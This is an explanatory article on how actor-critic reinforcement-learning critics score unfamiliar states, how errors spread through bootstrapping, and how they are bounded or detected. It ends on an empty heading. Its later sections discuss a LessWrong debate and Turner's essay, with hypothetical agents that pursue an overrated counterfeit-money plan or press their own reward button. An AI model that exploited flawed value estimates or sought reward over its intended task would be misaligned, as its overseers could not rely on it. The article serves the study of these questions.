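# Critic scores outside the training data and what the actor learns from them

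## Actors, critics and the data they learn from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents have two learned parts, an actor (also called the policy) that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Both are usually neural networks, and during training the critic's estimates help determine how the actor changes.

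A neural network returns a number for any input of the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its training. For example, a robot that delivers parcels in an office building might get a reward of 1 for each delivery. If a delivery takes at least ten steps and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 per cent, no situation can be worth more than about 10.5. In the corridors where the robot trained, the critic's estimates run from 2 to 9. But given a camera image from the roof, where the robot has never been, the critic might output 4,000.

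Some people answer yes, because the agent's training pushes it towards high scores and the roof has the highest score. Others answer no, because nothing ever happened to the robot on the roof that could have taught it to go there. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly a critic computes and when the rest of the agent uses it.

### What the critic estimates

A state, s, is the situation the agent is in, here the camera image and the battery level. An action, a, is what the agent does next, and the reward, r, is the number it receives for that step. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent should maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

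G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot's discount is 0.99, so a delivery 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as a delivery now.

Critics come in two forms. A state-value critic estimates

V(s) = E[ G | start in s, then follow π ],

the average return of an agent that starts in s and acts as the present policy acts. An action-value critic estimates

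Q(s, a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ],

which is the same average except that the first action is fixed. If you average Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose in s, you get V(s). The difference between them is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The letters V and Q do double duty in the literature, for the true averages and for a network's estimates of them. On the roof the two are far apart: the true V is at most 10.5 and the estimate is 4,000.

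Nobody hands the agent the true values, so it has to learn from its own steps. The basic quantity for this is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state the agent landed in, minus the estimate for the state it left. Suppose the critic values a junction at 6.0, the robot turns left and gets no reward, and the critic values the next stretch of corridor at 6.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is 0.99 × 6.5 − 6.0, or about 0.4, so the turn went slightly better than the critic had estimated. Training then raises the critic's estimate for the junction. It also makes the left turn more likely, because with an accurate critic the temporal-difference error equals the advantage on average.

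Bootstrapping means training a critic towards a target that includes its own estimate of a later state's value. The alternative is to wait until the run ends and use the actual return, which is free of the critic's errors but very noisy, since a single run involves a lot of luck. The slides for *Actor Critic Methods*, a lecture in Stanford's course CS 224R, list the drawback of bootstrapping as "higher bias if value is wrong (it always is)". Many practical systems combine the two, using several steps of real reward and then the critic's estimate for the rest.

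Language model training often adds another network, the reward model, which scores a finished text in place of a human judge. Its output serves as r, and the critic, if there is one, predicts that output. According to Stanford's slides, a reward model that learned from natural text may fail to give low scores to unnatural text. The slides also describe a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In this case the reward itself is wrong, whereas the robot's reward is correct and only the prediction of it is wrong.

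### A prediction is not an instruction

V(s) depends on the policy as well as the state. If the robot is outside a full mailroom and has not learned to open the door, a critic is correct to give that state a low value, because the robot's current policy will collect little reward from there. Once the robot learns to open the door, the correct value rises, even though the mailroom has not changed.

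A high V(s) means that an agent in state s that keeps acting as this one does will tend to collect a lot of reward. V(s) does not include a route to s. In the usual actor-critic design, the actor does not take V(s) as an input. When the robot is in a corridor, the actor turns the corridor image into an action without computing a score for the roof. Engineers could delete the critic after training and the robot would drive exactly as before.

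Q-learning has no separate actor. The agent computes Q(s, a) for each action in its current state and takes the action with the highest score, so an error in the critic's output immediately affects what the agent does. But the agent compares only actions in its current state. The roof affects its choice only if one of those actions has a high score because of the roof, and it would take some learning for an action to get such a score.

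### How the actor changes

For agents with a separate actor, the critic has its effect mainly during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, the policy gradient, in a form for tasks without a fixed end:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ], where s is drawn from the states the policy visits and a from the policy.

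Here θ is the actor's weights, J(θ) is the expected return, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that most quickly increases the quantity after it. So ∇ log π(a | s) is the change that makes action a more likely in state s. The advantage sets the size and sign of that change, so actions that did better than usual become more likely and actions that did worse become less likely. Practitioners often ignore the constant in front.

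The simplest algorithm that Levine and colleagues describe follows the formula almost exactly. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens. For every step, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts a baseline, typically V(s), to estimate the advantage. Then it shifts the weights a little in the direction of the average and starts again with the new policy.

The average runs over the states the policy visits and the actions it samples. A state the policy never visits has zero weight, so even a score of 4,000 there adds nothing to the average. This is the simplest reason to think the robot will ignore the roof, but it is not conclusive, because all states share the same weights θ. An update computed in the corridors also changes what the actor would do on the stairs.

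There is a further subtlety about which of the critic's errors count. Suppose the critic overrates the state the robot is in, and the algorithm uses V(s) only as a baseline. In expectation the error does nothing. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so pushing all of them by the same amount cancels out:

Σ V(s) ∇π(a | s) = V(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0, with the sums over all actions a.

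A bad baseline makes learning noisier without biasing it, but an error in the estimated value of the next state can bias it. In the temporal-difference error, V(sₜ₊₁) depends on which action the agent took, so the error does not cancel, and an action that leads into an overrated state gets too much credit. An error in the roof's estimated value starts to matter in this way when the robot first rolls onto it.

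### Three routes from a score to an action

In *sampled updates*, the agent acts, and training makes that action more or less likely according to its estimated advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works this way. According to Stanford's slides, PPO uses the advantage to reduce noise, reweights recent data so that it can take several gradient steps on one batch, and limits how far the policy can move from the one that collected the batch.

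*Pathwise updates* use more information from the critic than its score alone. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor proposes an action for a recorded state, and an action-value critic scores it. The algorithm then computes the slope of the score, which is how it would change if the action were slightly different, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the score. The agent may never have tried the proposed action, so errors in the critic's slope can pass directly into the actor.

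*Decision-time search* uses the critic while the agent is running. The agent generates candidate plans or actions, scores their predicted outcomes, and carries out the best one. An answer in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be ...* describes a typical design. A world model predicts the result of each action, an action network suggests promising actions, Monte Carlo tree search explores sequences of them, and a value network rates the outcomes. If the robot worked like this and considered a sequence that ended on the roof, that sequence would score highest, at 4,000, and the robot would head for the roof even though no training update had rewarded it for going there.

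All three are in current use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and MuZero among the major families of methods. SAC in its usual form makes pathwise updates, and MuZero searches with a learned model. A claim that the actor does or doesn't follow the critic may hold for one of these methods but not another.

The border between sampled and pathwise updates is also not sharp. In the general actor-critic algorithm that Levine and colleagues describe, states come from a store of past experience, but new actions are drawn from the current policy. They explicitly warn against using the stored actions. The algorithm then adjusts the probability of each new action according to the critic's estimate of its advantage. This has the form of a sampled update, but the agent never took those actions in those states, so the critic's estimate is the only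 evidence that they are good. In the robot's case, whether a real outcome supports the score matters more than whether the update is sampled or pathwise.

### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

How often a critic's score is based on a real outcome depends on where the data come from. An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, so it needs new samples after even a small change to the policy. An off-policy method can also learn from data that other policies collected, usually earlier versions of the same agent, which it stores in a replay buffer. Most off-policy agents keep acting and adding to the buffer, but in offline reinforcement learning the algorithm must produce the best policy it can from a fixed dataset, without trying any actions.

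A wrong score can last longer when an agent learns offline. An agent that keeps acting may act on an inflated estimate, get no reward, and use that result to lower the estimate. An offline agent can't collect new data to correct its estimates. Levine and colleagues describe its task as answering "what if" questions, because to do better than the behaviour in the dataset, the policy must do something the dataset does not contain, and the critic has to estimate how that would have gone.

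The training distribution consists of the states and actions that occur in training, with their frequencies, and anything unlike them is out-of-distribution. The actor and the critic can have different training distributions, and a step can fall outside one of them because its state or its action is unfamiliar. In medical treatment, an example that Levine and colleagues use for offline learning, the states are patients' symptoms and test results, the actions are treatments, and the data are records of what physicians did. A patient whose disease appears nowhere in the records is an unfamiliar state. If the policy proposes ten times the highest recorded dose for a patient with an ordinary infection, the state is familiar but the action is not.

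A state-value critic takes no action as input, so it can err only on an unfamiliar state, such as the patient with the unknown disease. An action-value critic can also err on an unfamiliar action, such as the tenfold dose. If an algorithm updates the actor on recorded states, the unknown disease never comes up in those updates, but the critic may well have to score the tenfold dose, perhaps thousands of times during training. The roof is an unfamiliar state, so evidence that actors exploit a critic's errors about unfamiliar actions bears on the robot only indirectly, though it does show that errors of this general kind can reach the actor.

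Agents also get into unfamiliar states without a critic leading them there. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from earlier work on imitation, which involves no critic. A policy learns from examples that show the best action in every recorded state, and it errs in a fraction ε of such states. Over a run of H steps, the best general guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy instead gets correct labels for the states it visits itself, the guarantee improves to Hε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a run of 100 steps, the guarantees are 100 mistakes and one, leaving aside a constant. The first guarantee is weaker because one mistake can take the policy to a state where the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds, and it may then go on making mistakes until the run ends. The delivery robot could reach the roof this way after a wrong turn at the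 stairs, even if the critic's 4,000 played no part.

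## How a critic scores states it has never seen

Training adjusts a critic's weights to reduce a loss, usually the sum of squared gaps between its outputs and their targets:

L(w) = Σ ( V(sᵢ) − yᵢ )², with the sum over the recorded states sᵢ.

The target yᵢ is the actual return or a bootstrapped estimate of it. If the robot never went onto the roof, the loss has no term for the roof and is the same whether the critic scores it at 4 or 4,000. The roof still gets a score, which depends on the network's structure, its starting weights and how gradient descent changed those weights to fit the data from the corridors.

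The simplest case is a critic that stores its scores in a table, with one entry for each action in each state. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that Q-learning on a fixed set of recorded steps finds the correct values for a slightly different world. In that world, every untried action ends the run and gives a reward equal to its initial entry in the table. Untried actions therefore keep whatever value the programmer gave them at the start, whether that was 0 or 4,000.

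In a network, all states share the same weights, so fitting the corridors also moves the roof's score.

### A critic with two weights

Suppose a critic has two inputs, "task done" (0 or 1) and "money held", and computes

V = w₁ × task done + w₂ × money held.

The critic's training data contain two states. The state (0, 0), with no task done and no money, has value 0, and the state (1, 1) has value 10. Any weights fit the first state, and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit the second.

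Gradient descent starts from zero weights. Both features equal 1 in the only state with an error, so each step raises both weights by the same amount, and they stop at (5, 5). This critic gives a state with no task done and 20 units of money a score of 5 × 0 + 5 × 20 = 100, which is ten times the highest value in training. The weights (10, 0) and (0, 10) fit the training data equally well, but they give the same state scores of 0 and 200.

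All of these critics fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent reached (5, 5) because in this example it never changes the difference between the two weights. If it had started from (3, −3), it would have stopped at (8, 2) and given a score of 40. The score also depends on the unit of money. If one unit is a dollar and the programmer records cents instead, the second training state becomes (1, 100), the money weight moves 100 times as fast as the task weight, and money ends up accounting for nearly all of that state's score. The same 20 dollars then score about 200. If the programmer records money in hundreds of dollars, the 20 dollars score about 0.02.

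The training data don't show whether reward comes from the task or the money, because the two always appeared together. More copies of the same two states would not separate them, but a new example with money and no task, (0, 1), would. If that state has value 0, then w₂ must be 0 and w₁ must be 10. Without such an example, a critic may rely on a feature that merely accompanied reward. The same could happen in the video game CoinRun if the coin always lay at the far end of the training levels, since the coin and the end wall would predict reward equally well.

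The (5, 5) critic can also score a state too low. It gives a finished task with no money a score of 5, but the correct score is 10 if the task earns the reward.

### ReLU networks beyond their data

Real critics have many more weights and often use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces joined at their edges, and the outermost pieces extend without limit.

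Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's predictions start to follow a straight line almost as soon as they leave the training data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the training range, moving outwards from the origin. The lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation every time. For two-layer networks, they also proved that the slope settles to a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments showed the same pattern in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

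A straight line is a good guess only if the true function is nearly straight. The networks in these experiments extrapolated badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one feature was constant in the data or some features were always negative. Xu and colleagues connect this with misleading correlations. If a collection of images shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly. The two-weight critic has the same problem, because the task feature always equals the money feature in its data.

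The delivery robot's true values lie between 0 and about 10.5. Any sloped line eventually leaves that range, so a ReLU critic will usually be wrong far enough from its data. Whether its scores are too high or too low depends on the slope at the edge of the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) reports fitting small ReLU networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the networks typically continued the trend they had at its edge.

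Smoother units don't necessarily prevent divergence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network of GELUs, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows without limit on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

These results are about inputs that move a long way in one direction, which camera images can't do because their pixels have a maximum brightness. There is evidence that image models tend to behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As the inputs differed more from the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. For a critic trained with a squared loss, that guess is the average of its training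 targets.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals than familiar ones. The output then came mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. If the robot's critic behaved this way, it would give the roof roughly its average score for the corridor, somewhere between 2 and 9.

The experiments did not include reinforcement-learning critics. The closest models predicted the reward for each possible answer to a classification question, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and their predictions drifted in the same way. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift will occur. Still, their results make 4,000 a surprising score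 for a roof image if the critic has fitted correct values in the corridors. It would be less surprising if the critic took a few unbounded numbers as input or had inflated training targets.

### Low scores and the effect of choosing the highest

A critic can score an unfamiliar state too low for several reasons. Its estimates may be falling at the edge of the training data, and if it extrapolates in a straight line, they keep falling beyond that edge. A critic whose estimates drift towards their average on unfamiliar states will underrate one that is unusually good.

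Starting weights can have the same effect. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) points out that a new network's outputs are close to zero and that training on positive targets raises them. Training has less effect on inputs that don't resemble the data, so their scores can stay low. This depends on the sign of the rewards. If the agent loses 1 point per step until it finishes the task, every familiar state has a negative value, and an unfamiliar state that stays near zero scores higher than all of them.

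The critic's errors go in both directions, but choosing the action with the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 5, and the critic independently scores each one 4 or 6 with equal probability. The scores are right on average, but the highest will be 6 unless all ten are 4, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will therefore almost always get 5 when the critic predicted 6.

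Fujimoto and colleagues use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data do not cover. They note that the error need not be positive on average, but maximization can turn it into persistent overestimation. Actions the data do not cover are especially likely to get the highest score because the critic's errors on them are larger. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three actions, only one of which is in the data. The critic is accurate on that action but overrates one of the others, so maximization picks the overrated action.

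This requires something that compares the scores. If you searched every possible camera image for the one with the highest score, you would very likely find an unfamiliar image with a large positive error. Q-learning doesn't search this way because it compares only the actions in the current state.

### How bootstrapping spreads an error

In Q-learning the target for a recorded step is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′ in the next state s′.

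The data contain s′, but they may not contain every action in s′. Suppose the critic overrates an untried action there by 100 points, and that action has the highest score. With a discount of 0.99, the target for the previous step is then 99 points too high. Once the critic has fitted that target, the error moves back another step and becomes 98. If the overrated route keeps the highest score, a state 100 steps earlier ends up about 37 points too high, even though the robot has visited that state many times. The critic fits its targets well in all these states, so the training loss can be low despite the error.

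So far the error shrinks as it moves back, but it can also grow, because the recorded step and the untried action share weights. For example, a critic might have a single weight, Q = w × speed, and train on data from a robot that has only driven at speed 1. One recorded step at speed 1 earned no reward. In the next state the actor proposes speed 2, so the target is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. With w = 1, the estimate for the recorded step is 1 and the target is 1.98. Training raises w to close the gap, which raises the target even more. If every update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its current target, w grows by 9.8 per cent each time. After 82 updates, the score for speed 2 is above 4,000, although the robot has received no reward.

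Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this loop self-excitation. Their analysis uses a quantity k(x, x′) that measures how much a training update at input x′ moves the output at input x. For one recorded pair x and the pair x* that supplies its target, the gap widens if

γ k(x*, x) > k(x, x).

In the speed example, k(x*, x) is twice k(x, x), so the values diverge for any discount above one half. For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues collect these influences into a matrix and show that the estimates diverge if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is positive. This result assumes that the policy's preferred actions and the pattern of influences have stopped changing.

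This condition predicted divergence well in their experiments. Runs with larger discounts had positive eigenvalues and eventually produced estimates above a million. In one run, they fitted a line to the inverse of the growing estimates between steps 450 and 500 and predicted that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, which is when training broke down.

They also measured how changing one prediction affects a distant one in an ordinary network with two inputs. A small change in the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) moved the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. In a ReLU network, influence can grow with distance because tilting a straight line slightly near its pivot moves the far end a long way.

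The analysis leaves out a common safeguard, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the targets. Yue and colleagues also say that the analysis does not extend to agents that keep collecting data, because new data disturb the pattern of influences.

Unlike the untried speed's score, the roof's score enters no target until a recorded step leads onto the roof. But if the values in the corridors grow out of control, the roof's score may rise too, because the critic uses the same weights for both. This is a more plausible source of the roof's score of 4,000 than extrapolation alone from estimates between 2 and 9.

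### What layer normalization limits

Layer normalization rescales the outputs of a layer in a network. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of those outputs and divides by their standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. The normalized outputs have about the same overall size for every input, so an extreme input can't produce extreme signals in later layers.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give a short derivation of what this does to a critic. Write ψ for the normalized signals, w for the weights of the final layer and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Then

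|Q(s, a)| = |w · relu(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖.

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because ReLU only replaces negative entries with zeros. The last step assumes that ψ has length at most 1. With the usual form of layer normalization, a layer of n units gives a length of about √n, so the bound is √n times larger, or 16 times for 256 units. The bound still applies to every state and action, including those outside the data.

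The bound depends on the size of the final weights, which the architecture does not limit. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for some choices of weights, networks with layer normalization can fit their training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient descent, however, restricts which weights a network can end up with. For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent, they also prove that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output finite everywhere. Without it, they show that some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee therefore depends on both the architecture and the training procedure, as did the two-weight critic's score of 100.

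Layer normalization also interrupts self-excitation. When Yue and colleagues added it to their two-input network, the influence of an update peaked at the updated point and faded with distance. In a simulated walking task, it kept the value estimates stable, while weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to regularize a network, did little to stabilize them. Layer normalization improved performance most when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the usual data, it raised the total score of an offline algorithm called CQL over nine movement tasks from 50 to 300, but with all the data it made little difference.

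Limiting the size of the scores does not put them in the right order. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* tested this on four offline datasets by training critics on recorded actions and then finding the actions they scored highest. The recorded actions averaged 0.62 to 0.84 of the maximum length the robot could perform. The highest-scoring actions were at 0.95 to 0.99, where the data were thin or absent. With layer normalization, they were still outside the data, at 0.94 to 0.99.

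*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* proposes adding a loss term that applies outside the data. The term trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions far beyond anything the robot could physically do, so scores tend to fall as actions get closer to that range. The method also scales up the rewards, which, combined with layer normalization, makes the network separate familiar from unfamiliar actions more sharply. These changes often improve the agent, but the low scores reflect the designers' caution, since nobody has observed what those actions lead to.

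### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to leave the score alone and try to recognize when it is unreliable. The usual method is to train several critics from different random starting weights and compare their answers. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the variance across N critics,

σ² = (1/N) Σ ( Qᵢ(s, a) − μ )², where μ is their average,

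as a sign that an input lies outside the training distribution. Shared data force the critics to agree on familiar inputs, while on unfamiliar ones their different starting weights can lead them apart.

But the critics in an ensemble may also agree on a score that the data doesn't support. If we train many copies of the two-weight critic, each from small random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, their scores for the state with 20 units of money and no task have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of only 1.4. If money is worthless, every copy is wrong by about 100, even though the copies nearly agree. In general, the average squared error of the critics is their variance plus the squared error of their mean, and disagreement measures only the variance. Critics with the same structure, data and training procedure can easily share an error, which shifts their mean without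 making them disagree.

More critics reduce the chance that all of them overrate the same action by accident. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* cites earlier work that relied only on an ensemble to protect against overestimation and needed up to 500 critics on some datasets.

Disagreement can nevertheless be useful in training. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, lower the bootstrapped target where the critics differ:

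y = r + γ ( Q_min − α σ_Q ).

Here Q_min is the lowest of the critics' estimates for the next step, σ_Q is their standard deviation, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On six simulated movement tasks, the best setting raised the average return by 18.5 per cent for one standard algorithm (TD3) and 18.8 per cent for another (SAC). These gains are averaged over the best scores of five runs, and they don't measure how often disagreement among the critics correctly identifies an unfamiliar input.

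Value estimates can fail to reveal a change in the environment that leaves the states looking the same, because they depend on what the critic has learned about each state. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish an agent in an unfamiliar state from an agent in an environment that no longer responds as it did in training. If someone waxes the corridor floor, the robot's camera image is familiar and its critics agree, but its wheels slip. Critics can also disagree strongly when the next state is exactly what would be expected from training, which causes a false alarm.

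Their detector therefore learns which state usually follows which. It raises an alarm when the next state deviates from that pattern by more than a threshold, which they set from errors on ordinary runs to achieve a chosen confidence level. They report that this improves detection by up to 17 per cent over earlier methods.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. One detector used disagreement among the members of an ensemble, which predicted the next state rather than the value. Several detectors recognized corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime with high accuracy. Delayed observations and changes in what the actions do were hard to detect, even when detectors compared each time step with the same step in normal runs. A roof image is more like a corrupted observation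 than a delayed one, so it should be among the easier cases, although LunarLander describes its state with a few numbers and the robot's critic works from camera images.

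## The case that an actor ignores scores it was never trained on

The roof's score of 4,000 can affect the robot only if the agent or its training uses that number. On one view, nothing uses it as long as the robot stays off the roof.

*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be ...*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, includes a clear statement of this view. Participants debated whether an AI system's safety must be adversarially robust, meaning it holds even when something is searching for inputs that break it. One participant said it must, because an agent's planner searches for whatever its critic scores highly, including the critic's mistakes. Another objected that an agent usually has no reason to look for those mistakes.

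Their main example is an agent trained to earn money by doing tasks. Because of some inaccuracy in training, its critic scores counterfeit money higher than real money. The answerer distinguishes this from self-deception. If the agent considers tampering with its memory so that it will believe it is rich, the critic gives the plan a low score because the predicted outcome contains no money. A plan to print banknotes gets a high score, since its predicted outcome contains them.

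The objector replies with ActorCriticBot, an agent with a separate actor and critic, like the delivery robot. ActorCriticBot never made counterfeit money during training, so its critic never gave the actor feedback on having made it. Without that feedback, no gradient strengthened the actor's response to things that lead to counterfeit money, such as a printing press and the right paper, so the actor gives them no weight when it decides what to do. But the agent did finish tasks and get paid, so gradients strengthened its response to signs that a task was under way. The actor doesn't choose by estimating the critic's score for each plan, so its choice doesn't depend on how highly the critic would score counterfeit money.

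The answerer pointed out that an agent able to plan a printing business could also plan to counterfeit money, since the two plans are similar. The objector agreed, but said the agent would not particularly want to do so. Similarly, most people who run a printing shop could work out how to forge a banknote, but few try.

### Optimized by a score or for it

The objector argues that the actor does not optimize for the critic's outputs, even though training uses them to adjust the actor's weights. To optimize for them, the actor would have to choose actions because they lead to high scores.

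One way to tell the two apart is to change the roof's score from 4,000 to −4,000 after training. This won't change the behavior of a robot that runs only its actor, but one that uses the critic to compare plans will start avoiding the roof.

This test would miss an actor that had learned an internal copy of the critic. The objector denies that ActorCriticBot decides by consulting such a copy, while the answerer expects the actor to contain many parts that anticipate the critic's reaction. But the copy would have formed from the critic's feedback in the corridors, where scores run from 2 to 9, so it would have to extrapolate a score for the roof and might not arrive at 4,000. It could still make the same mistake as the critic, just as many copies of the two-weight critic all overrated money.

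### Three unlikely choices

The policy gradient shows how much of the ActorCriticBot argument follows from the mathematics. It gives no weight to states the policy never visits, but the counterfeit-money state is rare rather than impossible. Suppose the agent gets there only by making three unusual choices in a row: it enters the printing room, loads banknote paper and starts the press. If each choice has a probability of 0.01, the agent makes all three in one episode out of a million. The chance that it never does so in 10,000 episodes is

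(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

In the exact formula, the state still has a tiny weight. The algorithm instead averages over the episodes it has recorded, so a state that appears in none of them contributes nothing. If the critic scores the counterfeit-money state at 100, there is a 99 per cent chance that no update uses that score.

The result depends on how long training lasts. After a million episodes, the chance that the agent has never reached the state falls to 37 per cent. A single visit could strongly reinforce starting the press. If the critic values the previous state at 5 and the step earns no reward, the temporal-difference error is 0.99 × 100 − 5, or 94.

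The calculation also assumes that the three probabilities stay at 0.01. If ordinary printing jobs earn high reward, training may raise the first two to 0.5, because the agent would often enter the room and load paper of some kind, including banknote paper. It would then reach the counterfeit-money state about 25 times in 10,000 episodes. The argument is therefore strongest for states far from anything the agent gets rewarded for.

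The choice of critic also matters. These figures are for sampled updates with a state-value critic, which scores only the states the agent reaches. In Q-learning, whose targets can include the scores of untried actions, an inflated score for starting the press would enter training as soon as the agent had loaded the paper. The agent needs only two unlikely choices to get that far, and the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 episodes is 63 per cent.

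### What the formula leaves open

Because all states share the actor's weights, its behaviour in an unvisited state can still change. Suppose a very simple actor decides whether to pick up money. Its input x is 1 if there are banknotes in view and 0 otherwise, and it picks them up with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θx)).

With θ at 0, the actor picks up banknotes half the time. During training, it sees banknotes only as payment for finished tasks, and picking them up brings reward. Training raises θ to 3 and the probability of picking them up to 95 per cent. If someone then puts the agent in front of a press full of counterfeit notes, a situation it never trained in, x is again 1, so the actor still picks them up with 95 per cent probability.

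θ would have ended at 3 whatever score the critic gave the press, whether 100 or −100. So the formula supports the claim that a score the agent never received does not attract the actor, but not the stronger claim that the actor will avoid the state. The actor may still go there because of what it learned elsewhere.

This affects the last step of the ActorCriticBot argument. If counterfeiting and honest printing both begin with buying paper and running a press, rewards for honest work will strengthen some of the behaviour that counterfeiting needs. To conclude that the actor gives counterfeiting no weight, you also have to assume that it learned in training to respond to something more specific than presses and paper.

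### Turner on reward

The argument draws on Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Reward changes the network, making some kinds of actions more likely in some kinds of situations, and Turner claims that it is not best understood as a measure of how good an outcome is.

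Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose a person trains an agent to put trash in a bin, pressing a reward button each time it succeeds, and the agent later works out what the button does. On Turner's account, the agent still has little reason to press the button itself, because training strengthened its tendencies to notice, pick up and throw away trash. Pressing the button would just make the agent more likely to press it again.

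Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, since evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals whose aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

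Turner also asks why an early agent would think about reward at all. If the bin is in a blue room, the thought "this will lead to a blue wall" is as true as "this will lead to reward", yet nobody expects the agent to become obsessed with blue walls. The comparison is weaker for an agent that trains on many tasks, because it sees blue walls in only a few of them, while reward follows success in all of them. Turner partly acknowledges this, accepting that a broad range of tasks could strengthen reward-based thinking, though each task would also strengthen the behaviour that solves it. He expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but less than about other things.

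A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of the environment and include PPO. The essay contrasts these with value iteration, which keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours, whether or not an agent has ever visited that state. A large reward anywhere in the table eventually affects the values everywhere else. If the roof really gave a reward of 4,000, a corridor 500 steps away would have a value of at least 26, well above the 10.5 available from deliveries, and the robot would set off for the roof. But value iteration would also correct a false estimate of 4,000, because it uses the rewards that actually follow from each state. Turner argues that real agents can't explore in the way such guarantees require, because an agent that tried every action at least once would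 soon destroy itself.

Turner's essay is about reward, while the critic's 4,000 for the roof is a prediction of reward. The objector in the LessWrong discussion extends the argument, saying that the value function is not the optimization target either. The answerer accepts Turner's claim about reward but is much less sure of this extension, with good reason. In most designs, reward arrives after the agent has acted, but the critic can score an action before the agent takes it, and some agents are built to use the critic that way.

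The original essay also claimed that, in policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue in general. His correction affects the ActorCriticBot argument, which similarly claims that feedback strengthened the actor's concern for whatever had led to reward. The policy gradient has terms for actions but no separate term for concerns, so which internal tendencies change along with the actions depends on the network.

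Turner suggests that a network changes most easily in ways that build on concepts it already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals. If actors learn like this, a robot that has been rewarded for deliveries will probably build on what it already knows about parcels and doors. The ActorCriticBot argument depends on this hypothesis about how networks generalize, or a similar one.

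### Values as habits of decision

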